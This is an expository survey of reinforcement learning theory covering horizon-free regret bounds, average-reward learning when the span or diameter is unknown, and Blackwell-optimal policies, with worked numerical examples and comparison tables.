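In 2018, every known upper bound for longer episodes grew at least linearly with H, while no lower bound grew with H at all. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that growth with H was unavoidable. This was plausible because the usual way to plan is to compute the value of each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the first, and errors can add up across steps. For the final answer to be accurate to within ε, it seems that each step's estimate must be accurate to within ε/H, which takes more data when H is larger.

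*Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2019) gives a partial answer. In its bound, H appears only in terms that do not grow with K. However, the largest of these terms is of order S^(3/2)·A·H^(3/2), which is about 126 billion for 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of a million steps. The bound is uninformative until K exceeds that number, and long tasks such as motor control usually have fewer episodes than steps per episode.

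Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?*, refuted the conjecture with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes growing only as a power of log H. The algorithm evaluates every policy on a finite list instead of estimating values step by step. The list contains a nearly optimal policy for every possible environment. To make it, the algorithm rounds transition probabilities and rewards to a grid with spacing of order ε/H, for fixed S, and includes an optimal policy for each resulting environment.

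The list is far too long for the agent to try every policy, but data from one policy can help to evaluate another. The algorithm stores the outcomes of each action in each state in the order they occurred. To simulate a new policy, it uses the next unused outcome for each action the policy chooses in a given state. The number of episodes needed then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, and so with a power of log H.

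This method takes exponential computing time and needs about S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy within ε of the best. For 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 25.6 billion episodes. The lower bound, SA/ε², is 4,000.

Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, returned to step-by-step planning and made it work. Their algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), estimates the transition rule from experience and computes, from the last step back to the first,

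Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′) + bonus

where P̂ is the estimated transition rule, the sum runs over the next states s′, and V_h(s) is the largest Q_h(s, a) over the actions, capped at 1. The agent takes the action with the largest Q_h. The bonus plays the same part as the confidence width in UCB1 and keeps the estimated values above the true ones.

Previous algorithms added extra terms to the bonus because V_{h+1} is itself an estimate, and those terms made the regret bound grow at least linearly with H. MVP avoids them by choosing the constants in the bonus so that a higher V_{h+1} never leads to a lower Q_h. If the estimate for one step is too high, so is the estimate for the step before it, all the way back to the start. The resulting regret is of order (√(SAK) + S²A) times powers of log(SAHK), and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

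### Where log H enters

In a simplified form, the bonus for an action that the agent has tried n times is √(variance · B/n). The variance measures how much the value of the next state depends on chance. B is the extra allowance needed to make all the confidence statements hold at once. The regret is at most about the sum of the bonuses over all steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most

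√(sum of the variances) · √(sum of 1/n) · √B

The sum of the variances need not grow with the length of the episode. For a fixed policy with known rewards, the variances over an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most 1/4 because the total lies between 0 and 1. The original proof for MVP bounded the variances less directly, which added a factor of log H. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) removed that factor.

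The sum of 1/n is harder to bound. If the agent tries an action in a state N times, those tries contribute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about ln N. A run of K episodes has KH steps, so N can be as large as KH, and the sum over all states and actions can be of order SA·ln(KH). If H is 2ᴷ, this logarithm is about 0.69K. Zhang and colleagues observe that the regret bound is then linear in K, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns.

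B depends on H because the optimal value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so the estimated transition rule has to be nearly right for H different value functions. If each of H confidence statements can fail with probability δ/H, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, but B is then of order ln(H/δ). Requiring the whole estimated transition rule to be accurate, state by state, instead makes B of order S + ln(1/δ), which removes H but increases the leading term by a factor of up to √S.

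### Early data removes H from the visit counts

If the sum of 1/n starts after the agent has already tried an action n₀ times and ends when it has tried it N times, the sum is about ln(N/n₀) instead of ln N. Suppose the agent can try some action at most 500,000 times in an episode of a million steps. One thorough episode gives an n₀ of about 500,000, and a million episodes give an N of at most 500 billion. Their ratio is a million, so the logarithm is 13.8. It stays the same for longer episodes because both counts grow in proportion to the episode length H. Without the early data, the logarithm is ln(KH), where K is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, that is 27.6 if each has a million steps and 82.9 if each has 10³⁰.

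The agent therefore needs to explore thoroughly at the start. Li and colleagues had it run every stationary policy, meaning every policy whose choice depends only on the current state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, such policies. Their guarantee was the first that does not depend on H, but it requires (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes, which grows exponentially with the number of states.

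The 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues greatly reduced the regret from exploration. Its algorithm chooses exploration policies based on the data it has collected, and it splits each exploratory episode in two. The agent uses one policy to try to reach a target state, then a second to try the target action there as often as possible. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm with an H-free regret bound, which is of order √(S⁹A³K). For 10 states and 4 actions, the bound is 40,000 times √(SAK). One reason is that the algorithm largely ignores reward while it collects its early data, so exploration still adds a lot of regret. Reducing that regret would not be enough to bring the bound down to √(SAK), because removing H from B in the way described above adds a factor of up to √S.

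### Rounding the values to a grid

Zhou and colleagues dealt with both problems in July 2026. To reduce B, they use the fact that optimal values never rise as fewer steps remain. An agent with 500 steps left can follow the best plan for 499 steps and then take any action. Because no reward is negative, it does at least as well as an agent with 499 steps left. The argument works only if the transitions and rewards are the same at every step.

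If every value is rounded down to a multiple of 0.01, the rounded optimal value of a given state starts at 1 or below and can only fall as the episode proceeds. Each change lowers it by at least 0.01, so it changes at most 100 times. With 10 states, the list of all ten rounded values changes at most 1,000 times, so there are at most 1,001 different lists, however long the episode is. For S states and a grid of spacing ε, the number is at most 1 + S/ε. The algorithm needs confidence statements only for these lists rather than for every step, so H disappears from B.

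Rounding can inflate the variance. Suppose the next state has value 0.5001 or 0.4999 with equal probability, so the variance is 10⁻⁸. After rounding down to two decimal places, the values become 0.50 and 0.49, and the variance is 2,500 times as large. A bonus based on the rounded values would be far too large.

The algorithm therefore puts values more than about 2ε from the average on a grid and handles the rest separately. The grid now also depends on the average, which raises the number of possible lists to at most 4S/ε². With the paper's choice of ε = 1/S², this bound is 400,000 for 10 states. That is not much smaller than the million steps of an episode, so the method gains little at this size, but the bound stays the same however long the episode is.

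For values close to the average, the proof uses the state-by-state confidence statement, with its extra factor of S. This factor is tolerable because small fluctuations contribute little variance. In any episode, the unexpected changes in the optimal value add up to at most 2S on average, whatever H is, so the variance from values close to the average adds up to at most 10εS per episode. Multiplying by the extra factor of S gives 10εS², which is 10 when ε = 1/S².

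To lose less reward to exploration, the algorithm follows a reward-seeking plan and switches to exploration only when the plan leads to an insufficiently explored action. It reserves the final stretch of each episode so that there is always enough time left to explore. This sacrifices little reward, because the last step of an H-step episode adds at most S/H of the optimal total. In the corridor with 101 rooms, if only room 100 gave a reward, the agent could get none without the 101st step. The millionth step could add at most about 1/10,000 of the optimal total. The agent may lose an episode's entire reward when it switches to exploration, and these losses produce the S⁸A³ term in the bound.

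All these bounds grow with the number of states. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, study environments that may have infinitely many states, each state and action being described by a list of d numbers called features. A table of transition probabilities would be too large to estimate, so their algorithm estimates the values directly. Their proof also relies on a limit, here polynomial in d, on how much the values can change from step to step. They call a bound "horizon-free" if it is nearly or fully independent of H.

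### The bounds in numbers

The table applies the regret bounds to an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the bound falls below K and so becomes informative.

| Result | Regret bound | Growth with H | Episodes until informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanette and Brunskill | √(SAK) + S²AH + S^(3/2)·A·H^(3/2) | Polynomial | 127 billion |
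| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | √(SAK) + S²A | Logarithmic | 550 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | √(S⁹A³K) | None | 64 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | None | 6.4 billion |

With 10 states and 4 actions, the S⁸A³ term in the 2026 bound is 6.4 billion. The leading term √(SAK) exceeds it only after about 10¹⁸ episodes. If we include the theorem's logarithms, with a failure probability of 1 per cent and all constants set to 1, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ episodes.

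These figures only illustrate the formula, because the formal theorem requires at least 200 states and 8 actions. For an environment of that size, the added term is about 1.3 × 10²¹. The theorem also requires episodes long enough for the exploration at the end to work, which for 200 states means at least about 8 trillion steps.

The 2020 bound looks much better in the table, but its logarithms contain H. Zhou and colleagues give its leading term as √(SAK)·log H in their abstract and as √(SAK·log H) in their table of earlier results. At a million steps, the two differ by a factor of 3.7. The 2020 abstract states only that the bound contains some power of log(SAHK). The proof ends with

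√(SAK · log₂(KH) · ln(2/δ))

and then reduces δ by a factor that includes H, so that the confidence statements hold at every step. H therefore appears in both logarithms under the root. For very long episodes the leading term grows like log H, as in the 2026 abstract.

This growth is slow. With a million episodes and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the two logarithms together multiply √(SAK) by about 24 when episodes have 100 steps and by about 35 when they have a million. With logarithms included and constants set to 1, the 2020 bound becomes informative after about 670,000 episodes of a million steps, and the 2026 bound after about 9 trillion such episodes. In this example, the 2020 bound is smaller than the 2026 bound at every K.

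More generally, if H is at most some fixed power of K, then log H is at most a constant times log K, so the 2020 bound is already independent of H up to logarithms of K. The 2026 result improves on it only when H is vastly larger than K, as with H = 2ᴷ. It matters mainly because it answers the theoretical question, proving that even then the leading term need not depend on H.

Researchers don't yet know whether the added term is necessary. If someone could eliminate it, learning in an MDP with many steps per episode would be no harder than in a contextual bandit, up to logarithmic factors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that someone might instead prove that a term somewhat larger than SA is unavoidable, which would mean that MDPs are harder when there are few episodes.

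### The algorithms still use H

The earlier algorithms, like the 2026 one, need the horizon as an input. Li and colleagues state that their learner is given H. MVP plans backwards from step H, and its schedule for updating estimates depends on KH. Planning in the 2020 and 2026 algorithms also takes longer as H grows, because they compute a value for every state at every step. With H = 2ᴷ, the regret bound would be fine, but the computation would be infeasible.

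The best policy can depend on H, as Li and colleagues show with a two-state example. With the example's rewards halved to fit the cap on total reward, an agent in the first state can stay and receive 1/(2H), or leave for good and receive 1/2. The best policy stays until the last step and then leaves, for a total of 1 − 1/(2H). A policy that always stays or always leaves gets only 1/2. An agent that doesn't know when the episode ends cannot time its departure correctly.

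If all episodes have the same length, however, the agent can find that length by playing the first episode at random and counting the steps until the reset. It then starts the algorithm in the second episode. This adds at most 1 to its regret. One episode isn't enough in the setting of Mandal and Radanović, where episode lengths vary at random. The doubling trick can similarly remove the need to know K, although every sufficiently long phase incurs the regret of early exploration again.

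### What resets contribute

Counting the steps of the first episode works because the agent is then reset, and the H-free algorithms also rely on resets when they explore. An agent that explores at the end of an episode may reach a state where it can't earn any reward, but it loses only the reward from the rest of that episode. Even billions of such episodes therefore add only a fixed amount to the regret, which becomes negligible as K grows.

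Resets also affect what regret measures, because the agent and the optimal policy it is compared with start each episode in the same state.

Kash, Reyzin and Yu (2024) state in *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* that results for tasks without resets often carry over to episodic tasks, but not the other way round. Their guarantee, for discounted tasks without resets, assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state with at least some minimum frequency and that the effect of the starting state fades quickly. The corridor violates the first assumption, because an agent that always stays in room 0 never visits the other rooms. Without resets, an agent that walks to room 100 and finds nothing of value must take another 100 steps to walk back.

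## What if the environment's own time scale is unknown?

When nothing resets, the agent acts in one unbroken run, and theorists usually judge it by its average reward per step. Let g* be the highest long-run average that any policy achieves. The regret over T steps is

R(T) = T·g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

In the corridor with 101 rooms, g* is 1, and an agent that walks straight from room 0 to room 100 and stays there has a regret of 100. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) treats this kind of initial regret as negligible, because the regret from learning is much larger in the worst case.

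This objective requires no discount factor or episode length. But the agent still has to decide how long it is worth accepting lower reward to get higher reward later, and the answer depends on an environment it doesn't know yet.

### Diameter and bias span

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter D, the travel time between the two states hardest to connect. An environment with a finite diameter is communicating, meaning the agent can get from every state to every other and so can recover from any mistake.

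The bias span measures the distance between states in reward instead of steps. A state's bias is how far an optimal policy's total reward, over a long run of T steps from that state, is above or below T·g*. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. It is at most D, because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step.

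In the corridor, the span and the diameter are both 100, but the span can be much smaller than the diameter. If every action outside room 100 gave a reward of 0.99, the walk would still take 100 steps but would forgo only 1 unit of reward, so the span would be 1. If the original corridor also had a lobby that the agent could leave for room 0 but never re-enter, the diameter would be infinite, while the span would rise only to 101. Theorists call an environment weakly communicating if its only unreachable states are ones like the lobby, which the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

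The span bounds how far ahead the agent must plan. Zamir and colleagues prove a lemma relating average reward to discounted reward, which implies that the best policy for a discount factor γ has a long-run average reward at most 2(1 − γ) times the span below g*. An effective horizon of 2·span/ε is therefore always long enough to keep the loss per step to at most ε. For the corridor and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 steps. A much shorter horizon is enough there, because walking from room 0 beats staying once γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 0.5, at an effective horizon of about 145. Below that, even an agent with a perfect map stays in room 0 and loses 0.5 per step forever.

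### Optimism when the scale is unknown

UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, needs neither the diameter nor the span. It extends the idea behind UCB1 from arms to whole environments:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities of every action in every state, with a confidence interval around each estimate.
2. Among all the environments that fit inside these intervals, find the one with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that achieves it.
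3. Follow that policy until the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled. Then return to step 1.

Ordinary planning can handle step 2, even though there are infinitely many environments to consider. The agent computes values by repeated updates, and in each update it chooses the most favourable reward and transition probabilities as well as the best action. In the corridor, an agent that has never seen room 1 assumes that it might give a reward of 1 per step, so it goes there. Either the reward is high, or the interval shrinks and the agent tries another room.

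The regret is at most of order DS√(AT), up to logarithms. The factor S√(AT) comes from estimation errors. After n tries of an action, its estimated transition probabilities are off by about √(S/n) in total, and these errors add up to about S√(AT) over T steps. The effect of an error depends on how much the values of different states can differ. In the optimistic environment they differ by at most D, because the true environment is among the candidates and the agent could always travel to the better state in D steps.

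Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(DSAT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, for 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 100, their upper bound becomes informative after about 4 million steps and the lower bound after 4,000.

### Algorithms that need the span

UCRL2 explores more than it should when the diameter is large and the span is small, because it allows for environments in which some distant state is far more valuable than any state in the true environment. An agent that knew the span could rule those environments out.

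REGAL, from 2009, discards every candidate environment whose span exceeds a given limit c, but nobody has found an efficient way to search the remaining ones. SCAL, introduced in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018), replaces that search with a simpler operation. After each update of the values, it lowers any value that exceeds the smallest one by more than c. Its regret is at most of order c·S√(AT), even if the diameter is infinite.

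The limit c has to be at least as large as the true span. If c is 40 in the corridor, the agent counts room 100 as worth at most 40 units more than room 0, but by walking there it forgoes 50 units that it could have earned by staying. It therefore stays in room 0, even with a perfect map. A very large c avoids this mistake, but the regret bound grows in proportion to c until c reaches the diameter.

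A third algorithm, EBF (2019), also needs an upper bound on the span. It was the first to reach the best possible rate, √(span·SAT), but nobody knows how to compute one of its optimisation steps efficiently.

One remedy is to guess a limit and double it when necessary. A variant of REGAL did something similar, but *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) identifies a major flaw in the proof of the variant's guarantee.

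Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first prior-free algorithm that runs efficiently and reaches the best regret rate. The algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates the differences in bias between states from the agent's experience. It restricts its optimistic values to the range the data allow and uses the same range to tighten its allowance for errors in the transition probabilities.

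The best rate arrives very late, however. The bound has a second term, which is of order

span · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20)

The exponent 9/20 is barely below 1/2, so the leading term dominates only when T exceeds span¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰. Theorists call this threshold the burn-in cost. For 10 states, 4 actions and a span of 100, the threshold is about 10⁷² steps.

### Why not estimate the span first?

Estimating the span before running an algorithm that needs it can take arbitrarily long. In *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) prove that no function of S, A and the span limits the number of samples needed to find a reasonably tight upper bound on the span, even if a simulator lets the algorithm try any action in any state.

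Their construction has three states:

- In state 1, the agent can stay and receive 0.5, or move to state 3 for nothing.
- In state 2, it can stay and receive R on average, or move to state 1 for nothing.
- In state 3, it can move to state 1, or try to reach state 2, which works with a small probability p. Neither action pays anything.

If R is 0.499, the best long-run plan is to settle in state 1. The agent can get there in one step from anywhere, and the span is 0.5. If R is 0.501, the best long-run plan is to settle in state 2. An agent in state 1 has to go through state 3 to get there, and needs 1/p further steps on average to leave state 3. For p = 0.001, the span is about 501.

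To estimate the span, the agent therefore has to find out whether R is above or below 0.5. If each reward in state 2 is 0 or 1, telling R = 0.499 from R = 0.501 with 99 per cent reliability takes about 1.35 million samples. Telling 0.4999 from 0.5001 takes a hundred times as many. The environment with the lower R always has three states, two actions and a span of 0.5, so those three numbers can't determine how much data is enough.

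The diameter D is easier to estimate than the span because it doesn't depend on rewards. Tuynman and colleagues guess a diameter, collect enough data to test the guess, and compute optimistic travel times between all pairs of states. If the longest time exceeds the guess, they double the guess and collect more data. The final estimate is at least D and at most 4D with high probability, and they use it in place of the span. This works, but the amount of data needed grows with D. In the example with R = 0.499 and p = 0.001, D is about 1,000, which is about 2,000 times the span.

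### Calibrating the horizon from data

The construction leaves a loophole. When R is close to 0.5, the agent struggles to find out which plan is better, but it loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. It may therefore find a good policy without ever knowing the span. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, prove that it can, given a simulator and known rewards. They call their method horizon calibration:

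1. Use the simulator to sample every action in every state n times, and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. List the powers of 2 between √n and n. These are the effective horizons to try.
3. For each one, find the best policy for the estimated environment with that discount.
4. For each of these policies, compute a lower limit on its true long-run average reward.
5. Return the policy with the highest lower limit.

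Leaving out terms of order 1/n, the lower limit in step 4 is

(1 − γ)·(smallest value of V) − α·√((span of V + 1)/n)

where V gives the policy's estimated discounted reward from each state, without the factor (1 − γ), and α is a logarithmic factor. The first term relies on a fact that holds at every discount: a policy's long-run average reward from any state is at least (1 − γ) times its lowest discounted value. The second term allows for errors in the estimated transitions. It depends on the span of V, which the agent can compute, instead of the unknown bias span.

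In the three-state environment with R = 0.501 and p = 0.001, given a million samples of each action, accurate estimates and α = 1, the method tries ten effective horizons, from 1,024 to 524,288. At 1,024, the best policy from state 1 is to stay there. V has a span of about 1.5, the error term is about 0.002, and the lower limit is 0.498. At 524,288, the agent would travel to state 2. V then has a span of about 500, the error term is 0.022, and the lower limit is only 0.478. The method chooses 1,024, which gives up at most 0.001 of average reward, without determining whether the span is 0.5 or 501.

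Zurek and Chen prove that the resulting policy falls short of g* by at most order √((span + 1)/n), up to logarithms. About SA·(span + 1)/ε² samples in total are therefore enough for a loss of at most ε, which is the best possible rate even for algorithms that are given the span. A second version of the method takes ε as input instead of n and keeps doubling the number of samples until its upper and lower bounds on g* are within ε of each other.

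The constants are large, as α contains a factor of 96. For 10 states, 4 actions, a failure probability of 1 per cent and a V with span 100, the error term falls below 1 only after about 3 billion samples of each action in each state. The result shows how the amount of data has to grow, but the constants would have to be much smaller for practical use.

### Learning without a simulator

In a single run, an agent can learn about a state only by reaching it. For some goals, this makes even knowing the span useless. Tuynman and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in its starting state but occasionally falls into a maze. It receives no reward there and gets out only by taking S − 1 correct actions in a row. With 20 states and 4 actions, the span is at most 20, but the first fall can take 1.7 trillion steps on average. Until then the agent can't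 learn the way out, and without it, its policy may be more than 0.01 below the best long-run average reward.

This rules out quickly finding a policy that is good in the long run, but it doesn't rule out low regret. Until the agent first falls in, it receives the maximum reward on every step. A regret guarantee covers only the reward the agent loses during the run, so it can be much easier to achieve.

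Zamir and colleagues measured what ignorance of the span costs in regret. Their algorithm, FOCUS, gives the agent the best rate in both cases, but with different additional terms. If the span is an input, the regret is at most of order

√(span·SAT) + span·S²A

up to logarithms. Without that input, the second term becomes span²·S³A, and for spans below 1 the first term is somewhat larger as well. Zamir and colleagues compare burn-in costs across algorithms. The table puts 10 states, 4 actions and a span of 100 into their formulas, without constants and logarithms.

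| Algorithm | Needs the span | Regret for long runs | Steps until it reaches the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | No | DS√(AT) | Never |
| SCAL | Yes | span·S√(AT) | Never |
| EBF | Yes | √(span·SAT) | About 10²⁰ |
| PMEVI-DT | No | √(span·SAT) | About 10⁷² |
| FOCUS with the span | Yes | √(span·SAT) | 400,000 |
| FOCUS without it | No | √(span·SAT) | 40 million |

"Never" means that no proof gives the algorithm the best rate, however long the run.

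### Two environments that look the same

When FOCUS doesn't know the span, it has a penalty that scales with the square of the span. Zamir and colleagues use a pair of environments to prove that no prior-free algorithm can avoid this penalty.

Both environments have two states, and the agent starts in state 1. It can stay there and receive a reward of 0.5, or try to leave, which gives no reward and takes it to state 2 with probability 1/B. In state 2 it receives a reward of 1. In the first environment it then stays in state 2 and keeps receiving 1 forever, while in the second it returns to state 1. The best policy in the first environment is to keep trying to leave state 1, and the span is B. In the second, the best policy is never to try, and the span is 0.5.

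The agent can't tell the two environments apart until it reaches state 2. Suppose its expected regret in the first environment is below T/4. Then it must reach state 2 with probability more than 1/4, because otherwise it would too often receive at most 0.5 per step. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/B, so the agent makes more than B/4 attempts on average. It makes just as many in the second environment, where each attempt loses 0.5, so its regret there is at least about B/8.

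Suppose a prior-free algorithm had regret of at most √(span·T) + span. Let T be 100 million steps and B be 100,000. In the first environment, the bound is about 3.3 million, far below T/4 = 25 million, so the agent has to look for state 2. Its regret in the second environment is then at least about 12,500, but the bound there is only about 7,100, so no such algorithm exists.

If the last term of the proposed bound is span² instead of span, the contradiction disappears. In the first environment, the bound is then over 10 billion, more than the number of steps, so the agent can satisfy it without looking for state 2. The proof extends the contradiction to every power of the span below 2 by making B proportional to √T.

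An agent that knows the span doesn't face this problem. If the span is 0.5, the agent can't be in the first environment, so it never needs to leave state 1. A simulator also solves the problem, because the agent can try staying in state 2 without first getting there. This is consistent with Zurek and Chen's finding that, with a simulator, not knowing the span doesn't increase the number of samples needed.

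### Using the run length instead of the span

When FOCUS is not given the span, it still needs the run length T. It sets γ to 1 − 1/T, so that the effective horizon is the whole run. Like SCAL, it also limits the differences between its estimated values, and it sets this limit to √(T/(S³A)). This suits a long run, in which the agent has time to explore for distant rewards. The guarantee holds once the limit is comparable to the true span.

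PMEVI-DT relies on T in the same way, with a limit of T^(1/5) on the span. In a run of 10 billion steps, that allows spans of up to 100. The limit in FOCUS for the same run would be about 1,600 with 10 states and 4 actions.

Setting γ to 1 − 1/T makes the discounted objective a close substitute for average reward. By the lemma above, the difference between them adds at most twice the span to the regret over the whole run. Earlier algorithms of this type couldn't use such a long horizon because they started with an optimistic value of 1/(1 − γ) for every action and corrected it one planning step at a time. The correction takes about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the whole run when γ = 1 − 1/T. FOCUS instead solves the estimated problem almost exactly whenever it updates its plan.

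As written, FOCUS is prior-free but not anytime. If the assumed run length in the corridor is 100 steps, the effective horizon is below the 145 steps needed, and even an agent with a perfect map stays in room 0 however long the run lasts. Assuming too long a run is also a problem because it raises the limit on values and leads to more exploration. With 10 states and 4 actions, the part of the bound that comes from this limit is about 6,300 for an assumed length of a million steps but 6.3 million for an assumed length of 10¹², which makes the bound useless if the run ends after a million steps.

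The doubling trick removes the need to know T. The guarantee of FOCUS holds from any starting state, so each phase can begin wherever the last one ended. While the phases are shorter than the burn-in cost, the regret in each is at most its length, and these lengths add up to less than twice the burn-in cost. In later phases the regret grows like the square root of the phase length, so summing over phases increases it by a factor of at most 3.41, as it did for bandits. Stopping in the middle of a phase adds at most the span to the expected regret, because no policy can collect more than T·g* plus the span. The resulting agent doesn't need to know T or the span. As with bandits, restarting is safe only if a bad phase can't do permanent damage.

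UCRL2 needs no such wrapper. Its confidence intervals depend on the current step, so it is already anytime, though with a worse rate.

### States that may be out of reach

UCRL2's guarantee requires a finite diameter, but the diameter can be infinite even when the span is finite. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric point out that designers often include unreachable states by accident. For example, a standard taxi simulation has a state for each of the 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of these can't be reached from any permitted start.

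Such states can cause an optimistic agent to fail. Suppose it has tried an action n times and never reached a certain unseen state. At step t, the agent still can't rule out a transition probability of order ln(t)/n, which is small but never zero. It also assumes that the unseen state might give a reward of 1 forever. Any chance of reaching that state, however small, would then make the long-run average reward 1, which is higher than that of every policy the agent has observed. The agent therefore keeps trying to reach a state that doesn't exist, and its regret grows linearly.

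Fruit and colleagues address this problem with an algorithm called TUCRL, for "truncated" UCRL. It treats a transition to an unseen state as impossible once the agent has tried the action more than about √(t/(SA)) times without observing it. For 10 states and 4 actions, this threshold is 158 tries after a million steps and 1,581 after a hundred million. Because the threshold keeps rising, the agent occasionally retries actions it had ruled out, which adds regret of order √(SAT) at most.

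TUCRL does not need to be given the diameter, span or run length T. Its regret bound holds for every T and is of order D√(ΓSAT) plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. Here D is the diameter and S is the number of states, considering only states the agent can reach. A is the number of actions, and Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. In the taxi simulation, averaged over 20 runs, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned. When the researchers removed the unreachable states, the two did about equally well. SCAL, which was given an upper bound on the span, did better than TUCRL.

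In a smaller test with three states, TUCRL's regret jumped each time the algorithm tried again to reach an unreachable state. The jumps became less frequent, but the regret still grew like √T, while SCAL's appeared to grow only logarithmically.

Fruit and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable. In their example, the agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.5 per step or try to reach another that gives 1 per step. Each attempt succeeds with probability ε, which may be zero. If ε is zero, an agent with logarithmic regret makes only about ln T attempts in T steps. Until its first success, it behaves the same way when ε is positive, so it will probably miss the better state unless ln T is at least comparable to 1/ε. It may therefore need about e^(1/ε) steps to start learning, or about 5 × 10²¹ steps for ε = 0.02. An agent that learns in a reasonable time for every positive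 ε has to keep making attempts, so its regret can't be logarithmic when ε is zero. The proof also covers algorithms that know T in advance.

TUCRL's guarantee holds even when the agent can never reach some states, but it assumes that the agent can always return to its starting state. It therefore doesn't cover environments with states that the agent can enter but never leave.

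## Can one policy do well under every sufficiently long discount?

Blackwell proved in 1962 that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, called a Blackwell-optimal policy. An agent that fully knows the environment can use such a policy, but a learning agent can't always tell which policy is Blackwell-optimal or how close to 1 the discount factor must be.

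Suppose room 0 of the corridor still gives 0.50 per step, but room 100 gives only 0.51. Walking to room 100 then has value 0.51·γ¹⁰⁰, which beats staying only if γ exceeds 0.9998, an effective horizon of about 5,050 steps. The required horizon grows as the two rewards get closer.

| Reward per step in room 100 | Effective horizon above which walking is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 145 |
| 0.51 | 5,050 |
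| 0.501 | 50,050 |
| 0.5001 | 500,050 |
| 0.50 or less | None |

### Why such a policy exists

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline the standard proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The proof covers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state, since for each γ, at least one such policy is optimal.

1. The values of such a policy solve a set of linear equations with γ in the coefficients. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
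2. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero at every γ or zero at only finitely many.
3. There are finitely many policies and states, so there is a last γ below 1 at which any two policies change places. Beyond it the ranking is fixed, and a policy that is optimal at one γ is optimal at all larger ones.

The proof fails in infinite environments. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of (k − 1)/k if it presses at step k. Waiting always raises the reward a little, so an agent that optimizes only for the limit never presses the button. With discounting, the best time to press is near the square root of the effective horizon, so about step 100 for a horizon of 10,000 and step 1,000 for a horizon of a million. No single plan is therefore optimal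 for every long discount.

Blackwell optimality also breaks ties. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train language models to maximise accuracy first and brevity second. Suppose one policy answers 90 per cent of questions correctly in 500 steps each, and another answers 89 per cent correctly in 100 steps each. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the shorter policy wins at effective horizons below about 36,000. Above that, the more accurate policy wins, and it also beats any equally accurate policy that takes more steps.

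### How long is long enough?

A policy can be optimal over a range of discounts, stop being optimal, and become optimal again later. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent makes a single choice among three options, whose discounted rewards (without the factor 1 − γ) are

- 1 for the first option,
- 6γ − 8γ² for the second,
- (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² for the third.

The first option is best up to γ = 1/4, worse than the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and best again from 1/2 onwards. The third option ties with it only at γ = 3/4, so someone who solved the problem at exactly that discount might pick the third option, which is worse at every higher γ. With longer reward sequences, the best choice can switch back and forth any number of times. Finding that the same policy is best at several successive discounts therefore doesn't prove that it is Blackwell optimal.

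Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point beyond which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In the three-option example it is 3/4. They give the first upper bound on it that makes no assumption about how the states connect. The bound requires all rewards and transition probabilities to be fractions with a known common denominator m. Any γ at which two policies switch rank is then a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and γ = 1 is always another root. A theorem from 1979 gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial, so the γ at which the policies switch must be at least that far below 1.

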